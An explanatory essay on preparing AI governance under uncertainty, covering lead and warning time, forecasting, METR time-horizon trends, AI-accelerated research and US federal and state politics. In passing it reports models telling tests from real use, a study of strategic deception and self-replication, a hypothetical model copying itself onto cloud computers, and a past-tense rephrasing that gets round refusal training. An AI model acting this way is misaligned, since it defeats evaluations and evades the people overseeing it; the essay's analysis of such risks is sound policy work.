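# Preparing AI governance under technical and political uncertainty

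## Why AI governance is prepared before the facts are known

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements that people use to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of these take years to build. A parliament has to draft, debate and pass a statute, and then a regulator has to hire staff who understand the systems well enough to enforce it. Meanwhile, both the systems and the governments change. Anyone who wants a measure ready on time therefore has to start work before knowing the technical and political conditions it will apply to.

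How early a government needs to start preparing a measure depends on two intervals. *Lead time* is the time between deciding on the measure and having it in working order. *Warning time* is the time between the first clear evidence that the measure is needed and the moment when the need arrives. A government can wait for the evidence and still be ready if warning time is at least as long as lead time. Otherwise, it has to start before the evidence appears, by at least the difference. Suppose a testing agency takes three years to set up, and clear signs of danger appear one year before the danger does. The government then has to decide to found the agency at least two years before those signs appear, when opponents can accurately say that nobody has shown a need for it.

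Much of the disagreement about preparing for advanced AI is about how much warning there will be. Someone who expects gradual progress, with many visible problems along the way, expects a long warning time and can reasonably ask for proof before acting, while someone who expects a sudden jump in capability expects almost none.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the *pacing problem*. Legislatures deadlock and agencies take years to revise their rules, so some new problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. The gap is large for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically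 takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. After the first edition came out in January 2025, they published an interim update, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Legislatures have a harder task than the report's writers, because they must also agree on what to do about the technology.

Faster legislatures would not fully solve the problem of governing a new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, steering has become slow and costly. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological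 Determinism* (2018), a blog post on technology policy, describes Collingridge's dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. But the two seem distinct, because a parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem and would still not know, in the early years, what to legislate against.

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the dilemma in terms of two things a society needs: knowledge of the risks and their causes, and control, meaning the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act on that knowledge. As a technology spreads, knowledge tends to grow, but control tends to weaken because people and firms that have come to depend on the technology resist restrictions on it.

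Parson does not think this makes regulation hopeless, and he cites four decades of experience. Industrial democracies cut pollution even from novel machines because the pollutants were already familiar. Airlines and nuclear operators kept disasters rare through layers of redundant safety equipment, which worked partly because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the facilities. His hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well. However, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it, and in this one respect AI resembles nuclear power more than the car. Open-weight models weaken this advantage because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall them after release.

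Collingridge also proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite these much less often. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they can easily correct, and watch for a technology becoming entrenched, so that society can reverse mistakes it could not foresee. A similar recent idea in AI policy is *radical optionality*, which holds that governments should build the capacity to act later without yet deciding what they will do.

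### The evidence dilemma

The AI-specific version of this problem is the *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues write that the capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt and entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The term already appeared in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

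The evidence dilemma differs slightly in emphasis from Collingridge's, which was mostly about losing control of a technology as it matures. The evidence dilemma is about how little a policymaker can know when making a decision. Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for this. First, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. Second, developers know a great deal about their own systems, including the results of internal tests and the safety problems that arose during development, and keep much of it to themselves.

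Governments can do something about the second reason fairly soon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that advised California's governor, recommends mechanisms that actively and frequently generate evidence about the most capable models. A duty to disclose test results or report incidents commits a government to little and can give it more warning before it has to decide on other measures. But such a duty only reveals what somebody already knows. If nobody can yet measure a dangerous capability reliably, the disclosed measurements will be unreliable too.

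### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A motor insurer does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but it knows from its records roughly how many will. With ordinary risk like this, the parties to a decision agree on what can happen and how likely it is, so they can compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. Under *deep uncertainty*, they cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them.

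Forecasts of AI belong in the second category. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the methods people use to predict when AI will do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Differing definitions explained some of the disagreement, but much of it had other sources. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reached very different conclusions about timing and risk. Survey results are also unstable. The median date experts gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between one large survey and the next a year later. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes several plausible scenarios for AI to 2030, from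 a plateau to an acceleration, without assigning them probabilities. The OECD holds that current evidence cannot rule out any of them.

Officials usually prepare for disasters through *predict-then-act* planning, in which they list the threats, multiply the likelihood of each by the damage it would do, and prepare for those that score highest. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage, and a familiar hazard has an expected damage of 10 units. The catastrophe ranks above the familiar hazard if an expert gives it a probability of one in ten, for an expected damage of 100 units, but below it if another expert says one in a thousand, for an expected damage of 1 unit. When experts disagree this much, the ranking depends mostly on which expert the officials asked.

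Britain's pandemic planning shows that preparations can fail even when a government ranks its risks well. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the government's official register of national risks. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on, and the preparations had not allowed for that. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use the case as a warning for AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, and judge that the mistake made the response ineffective. The planners had anticipated a pandemic, but which measures would work depended on details they got wrong. An official review afterwards recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how they affect one another.

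*Monitor-and-adapt* planning, which specialists in deep uncertainty developed in the 2000s, starts with the question of what a government would need to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, a planner can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to order a shutdown. The planner repeats this for many scenarios, then favours capabilities that help in many of them or protect against the worst at low cost. Officials then watch for signposts agreed in advance and revise the plan when one appears. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the purpose of one such method, robust decision making, is to improve decisions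 rather than predictions.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the approach on four kinds of AI crisis: biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to concentrate power. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could field the necessary capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios, and much less of the other two. The evidence is thin because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, with at most two ratings for each. When several scenarios fitted a slot, it also chose the more severe one. The researchers say they do not hold the results strongly.

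Monitor-and-adapt planning still requires some prediction, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them concerned terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism. The method also tends to identify more desirable capabilities than any government can pay for, so forecasts still have a role. Sarma and colleagues argue that some forecasting inputs, such as trends in computing power, are informative about the near future, and that the rest can serve as scenarios. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare a response to a contingency while still disagreeing about its probability.

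### Technical and political uncertainty

AI planners face two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty covers what future systems will be able to do, when, how they will fail and whether researchers will find ways to make them safe. Political uncertainty covers who will hold power, whether rival states will cooperate, and how much *political will* there will be, meaning how much sacrifice and delay those with power will accept to reduce AI risk. Some questions are both technical and political, such as who is likely to build advanced systems and how they will use them, which the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* puts under a separate heading.

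Technical and political uncertainty affect each other, so it is hard to plan for them separately. When the science is uncertain, interested parties can more easily argue for the conclusion that suits them. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody is sure how large a catch a fish stock can bear, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards, and people overfish despite laws against it. A company or ministry that wants to carry on can take advantage of a disputed safety test in the same way.

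Rivalry between countries is a second link between technical and political uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it believes others are not adopting them. A technical surprise, such as a rival's unexpectedly strong model, can therefore reduce the will to regulate just when the need grows. A frightening accident could strengthen that will, and planners do not know which will come first. Politics in turn affects how much people learn about the technology, because governments decide whether to fund independent testing and what companies must disclose.

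What a government can usefully demand also depends on *technical safety progress*, meaning advances in evaluating, aligning, monitoring, safeguarding and securing AI systems, and in verifying agreements about them. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue what its developers and users intend. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help a novice develop a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers could not rule this out for their new models, and released them with additional safeguards. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is common, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get round it. *Verification* means checking that somebody is keeping to a rule or promise, for example by having outside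 auditors examine whether a company follows its own safety policy. A legislature can pass a law at any time requiring developers to test for some danger, but they cannot meaningfully comply until someone has devised a test that works.

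## What is unknown about how AI will advance

A government preparing for advanced AI has to guess what future systems will be able to do, and its choice of measures depends on that guess. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, it has time to found a specialised agency and train its staff, but if they are two years away, it will mostly have to rely on the agencies and legal powers it already has. Its plans also depend on how fast systems improve, what drives the improvement, how soon other developers can copy the leaders, which dangerous ability appears first and how hard the systems are to align.

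### When a capability will arrive

Published forecasts of human-level AI range from the next few years to the next century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. AI that matches humans across most tasks is usually called *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, but forecasters define the term differently. Sarma and colleagues collected many of these forecasts in a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised.

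| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines fully automate human labour | Even odds by 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website, early 2026 | A system passes the website's own tests for AGI | About 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030, revised from about 2027 |
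| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, January 2026 | Models perform like Nobel laureates in several fields | Within one to two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Comparable to a "technology of the century" |

The two survey medians are 69 years apart, although the questions sound alike. Part of the gap arises because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but the wording of the question probably accounts for some of it too. Metaculus has to choose tests that somebody can check, which narrows the target and probably makes its forecast date earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, uses a stricter standard in its forecasting model. It requires systems to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts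 of "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2033" may therefore describe quite different systems.

Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement, and Sarma and colleagues trace much of the rest to three disputes: whether developers can reach human-level AI by scaling up today's kind of system (capability), how quickly such AI would change the economy (diffusion), and how quickly it would keep improving (takeoff).

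Optimists about AI capability point out that models have improved predictably, over a very wide range of sizes, as developers added computing power and data, and they see no reason in principle for this to stop. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun think that today's language models do not understand how the world works and cannot plan, and that more computing power will not fix this. Developers may also run out of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if the resulting models can handle tasks unlike any they have seen. The optimists expect AGI by the early 2030s and want urgent spending on safety, while the firmest sceptics expect it in the 2050s or later and worry more about preparing too much.

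Past forecasts give little reason to trust any one date. In one analysis of 95 predictions about AI, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, cites a finding that forecasters in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis, of different questions, was more favorable to Metaculus but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts and skilled generalist forecasters debate existential risks for months, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

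Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2020, an influential model by Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Later analysts who updated similar models with newer trends got about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, revised his forecast to a later date.

Sarma and colleagues therefore rank the available signals by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They give a high rating to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continued improvement of models with scale, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The high rating for investment seems generous, since the companies that spend the most also publish some of the boldest forecasts, and a company may spend heavily only because it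 fears a rival will reach AGI first. The ranking still gives officials a reason not to write a law that only makes sense if AGI arrives in 2030.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips, and chipmakers then adopted it as a timetable because each expected to lose to competitors if it fell behind. A forecast that AGI is near can attract money and talent that bring it nearer, and a frightening forecast can lead to regulation that delays AGI. This makes forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have acted on the warning and prevented it.

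### Measuring how fast AI improves

Researchers usually track AI progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can score, but these quickly become less useful. MMLU, introduced in 2020, tests expert knowledge in 57 subjects. The best-known model at the time scored about 43%, and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, too close together for their scores to distinguish them well. Sarma and colleagues call this saturation. Some of the gains may not reflect greater ability, because test questions can end up in the training data. In one experiment, researchers hid an answer option from GPT-4, and it correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time.

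METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with 228 tasks and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

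METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times resemble new hires who know nothing about the project. Models do worse on messier work. A time horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that a model can do a day's work in any job.

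Even specialists struggle to extrapolate the trend one year ahead. On 14 January 2026, when the leading time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But METR had so few long tasks that its 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show whether her forecast was slightly or badly wrong.

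### A worked example

Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI systems can complete software projects that take a person 160 hours, or about four working weeks. It begins drafting when the leading time horizon is 16 hours. The horizon then has to grow tenfold, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the number of days the government has:

| Doubling time | Period METR measured | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
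|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 296 days |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 435 days |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 651 days |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 1,200 days later, in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. A law that took 1,200 days would come too late at all three rates, by about 18 months at the slowest and two and a half years at the fastest, so the dispute over the doubling time does not affect whether to start early on a measure this slow. The dispute matters much more for quicker measures. A regulation that took 500 days under existing legal powers would be ready in time at the slowest rate but late at the other two.

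The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because it starts where METR's measurements became unreliable. In May 2026, METR began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set.

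*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could move them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. The date on which a model really reached 160 hours could therefore shift by about 107 days at the fastest rate in the table and 236 days at the slowest. The choice of period affects the doubling time more than errors in the completion times do, because the rate since 2024 is more than twice the rate since 2019.

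Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Using METR's data, he finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond this range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in AI time horizons since 2023 was within this easier range, so it may be a poor guide to how hard it will be to go from 16 to 160 hours.

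### Whether AI speeds up AI research

All three rates in the example assume steady doubling. Progress could accelerate if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement* when each system develops its successor without human help. The takeoff dispute is about whether progress will accelerate in this way. The answer determines whether a government can observe progress and revise its rules every year or two, or needs its strongest measures ready before the acceleration begins.

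People who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up research slightly before it does so dramatically, which would leave years of warning. Others fear that an AI company could make years of progress in months inside its own laboratory, before outsiders noticed. Still others expect research to run into obstacles that AI cannot easily remove, such as a shortage of chips or new theoretical ideas. They think a decade or more could pass after AI had automated the research before systems far exceeded humans.

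The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers were still in control and mainly used the models as assistants. If the pace of progress doubles, a government that expected two years of warning will have one year to prepare.

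This evidence is strong for one company over one year, but outsiders cannot check all of it. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further gains, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also notes that the acceleration is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, so an agency that tested only released products might have missed the acceleration.

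Estimates of how much AI raises individual researchers' productivity are much weaker. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

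Developers' own risk assessments have not resolved the question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before full automation. Its November investigation found an acceleration of roughly this kind.

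Other results suggest what may still be holding AI back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training one to choose a promising research direction is harder because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

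So far, these findings fit a gradual takeoff somewhat better than a sudden one, but they do not show how long judgement will remain an obstacle. Requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does could warn governments earlier than testing released models would. OpenAI supports such a requirement.

### What drives the improvement

Developers can improve a system by training it with more computing power, finding better algorithms, or letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Regulators should watch different things depending on which of these matters most.

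The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold each year since 2010. Regulators can observe training computation comparatively easily, so a law can use a *compute threshold*, a cut-off set by the number of operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues call such cut-offs crude, because computation does not determine capability and developers can stay just below them. Better algorithms make the problem worse by allowing a smaller training run to produce an equally dangerous model. If the gains come from computation during use, a model that passed its tests on release can become more capable later because its users pay for more computation.

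The acceleration at Anthropic shows the risk of tracking training computation alone. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, so a regulator who tracked only that measure would probably have seen nothing unusual.

Computation during use clearly matters, but researchers have not cleanly isolated its contribution. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests on 43 benchmarks of models working without *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes under these conditions, a figure that had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's figures for models that can reason at length and use tools run to many hours. The gap is very large, but it does not measure the value of written reasoning exactly because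 the two sets of tasks differ. Written reasoning also matters for oversight, since people can read it more easily than a model's silent computation.

### How soon others can copy it

A rule aimed at the leading developers controls a dangerous capability only until somebody else can reproduce it. If copying takes five years, a government can concentrate on a handful of companies. If it takes six months, restricting those companies works for only six months, and the government should use that time to prepare for wide access, for example by repairing vulnerable software or having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. The delay before a comparable open-weight model appears is especially important, because once that model is released, no rule on the original developer can restore control.

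The same delay in months can mean very different gaps in ability. If time horizons double every 89 days, a developer six months behind the leaders has models with about a quarter of the leaders' horizon, and if horizons double every 196 days, about half. Even when the gap is large, the trailing developer's models may be dangerous. If a year ago the leaders passed the level at which a model can help build a weapon, a developer six months behind has passed it too.

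The length of the delay also depends on whether it is counted from when a company first has a model or from when it releases one. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Comparing only public models leaves out the time a company has already had a stronger one in private, and so underestimates its lead. If AI increasingly does the research, leading companies could also extend their advantage by keeping their best models for their own use. This would give governments more time before the capability spreads, but it would also concentrate the capability in fewer hands and make it harder for outsiders to see.

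### Which dangerous ability comes first

AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system could be dangerous in one field long before it matches humans in general. If a government expects the first danger to be AI that helps people make biological weapons, it needs disease surveillance and controls on DNA suppliers. If it expects hacking first, it needs faster software repairs. If it fears losing control of AI systems, it needs ways to detect and shut down a misbehaving model. Few governments have the resources to do all of this at once.

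Hacking has produced the most visible incidents so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. But some dangers leave much less evidence than others, so visible incidents are not a reliable guide to what comes next.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead developers to lose control of a system. They assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated most of the properties only "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, which had the broadest evidence. For autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself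 without permission, they found two studies with opposing results. They rated situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, "weakly implausible". That rating fits poorly with Bengio and colleagues' observation that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, though it depended on how strictly the team scored the studies.

These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of disaster. They cover only systems available up to mid-2025, and newer systems have since surpassed them. More importantly, researchers cannot responsibly test a dangerous system in real conditions to see whether it would escape, so realistic evidence may never exist for the worst cases. A government that ranks dangers by the strength of the evidence will tend to put loss of control near the bottom, even if the danger is large. Uuk and colleagues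 conclude that regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk, but they also advise against taking resources from risks with better evidence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an ability can exist for years before it changes much outside the laboratory. Their essay represents the slow side of the dispute RAND describes over how fast AI will spread. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow. AI users also face regulators, legal liability, reluctant staff and the work of reorganising a business. On this view, governments will have time to observe and respond to many of AI's effects.

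Some evidence suggests that AI's practical progress is slower than some forecasts imply. A study of Danish workers found that AI had little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that AI does far worse on real work. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

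Opponents reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that more capable systems might help businesses overcome the obstacles to using them. The lack of productivity gains so far is not conclusive, because electricity also had little effect on productivity for decades before it transformed industry. METR's findings at Anthropic raise a different problem, because AI research could accelerate inside one company while the rest of the economy barely changed.

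The normal-technology view therefore seems stronger for jobs and economic growth than for security. Millions of employers have to change how they work before AI transforms the labour market, but one group with a capable model might be able to carry out a serious attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that a theoretical capability may not shift the balance between attack and defence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures respond to demonstrated capabilities, while policies for workers can wait for observable effects such as lost jobs or falling wages. They warn that governments still have to build the means to respond beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work.

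## What is unknown about the political conditions

A government that correctly predicts what AI systems will be able to do in five years still cannot be sure its plans will survive, because someone else might be in power by then. Plans that rely on executive orders instead of legislation are especially vulnerable, since a new president can revoke those orders on the first day. Plans also assume a certain amount of political will, and officials who are willing to ask companies to publish their test results may refuse to delay a profitable model by six months.

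In a federal country, planners also have to guess which level of government will have the power to act. American states can regulate AI, but Congress can override their laws through *preemption*. A state agency might spend two years preparing to enforce a law that a federal statute then preempts. Many plans for advanced AI also depend on cooperation from rival countries, because a limit on dangerous training runs protects people much less if only one country observes it.

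### Policy windows

Governments often ignore a proposal for years and then adopt it within months. The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after studying the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon saw problems, proposals and politics as developing separately, rather than in a sequence where politicians notice a problem, officials work out the options, and politicians choose the best one. Public attention shifts from one problem to another, while specialists spend years drafting and revising proposals, often with some other problem in mind. Elections and changes in the national mood happen on their own schedule. A *policy window* opens when the three coincide, so that people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and those in power have a motive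 to adopt it. These windows are brief, and most close before anyone has used them.

Proposals take a long time to develop because specialists need to be convinced that an idea would work, fits their values and has a tolerable cost, and that voters and elected officials might accept it. Experienced advocates do this work early and then, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". This suggests drafting an AI incident-reporting law before an incident happens. A legislator who wants to respond to an accident within weeks will mostly choose among existing drafts, and the best-prepared draft is not necessarily the best policy. Cairney and Zahariadis note that a problem may keep politicians' attention only when they know a solution exists, so having a draft ready may also help to hold their attention.

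Later scholars have qualified this account. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews their work and reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis or accident does not automatically open a window. It is more likely to do so if the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to mobilise. Other researchers separate an *agenda window*, in which a proposal gets serious attention, from a *decision window*, in which it has to get past vetoes and win enough votes. A frightening AI accident could open an agenda window without opening a decision window. Critics also ask whether Kingdon's account makes testable predictions or only describes events afterwards. The account gives planners a good reason to prepare, but they cannot use it to predict when a window will open.

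### A reporting rule that ran out of time

US federal policy since 2023 shows how fast political conditions can change. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information about powerful AI models and large computing clusters. The department soon gathered initial responses to a mandatory survey of major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

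In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent version. Companies would have had to notify the government every quarter if they trained models or acquired clusters above set compute thresholds, according to the summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, called the information vital to ensuring that the models were safe, reliable, and able to withstand cyberattacks. The rule would have reduced the part of the evidence dilemma caused by developers' secrecy.

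The department proposed the rule about ten and a half months after the order and had not made it final by mid-November, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election. Trump revoked Biden's order, then less than 15 months old, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records.

Plans that relied on federal reporting lost their basis that day. A president can issue an order quickly because it doesn't need Congress, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly. A finished regulation would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take public comments on it. The officials were therefore working to the known date of the next inauguration as well as the unknown date when dangerous systems would arrive.

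### The dispute over state laws

After federal reporting ended, the states became the main source of new AI rules, and technology companies asked Congress to stop them. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). State legislators could therefore still regulate AI, which set back companies that had planned for a decade without state rules.

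The companies had a serious argument. Their trade group, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. The group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

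Supporters of preemption turned to the president after failing in Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, arguing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler may well be right, but federal pressure can affect a state without a court ruling. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White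 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". At the beginning of June, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order partly revived plans for government testing, although Trump had earlier cancelled mandatory reporting.

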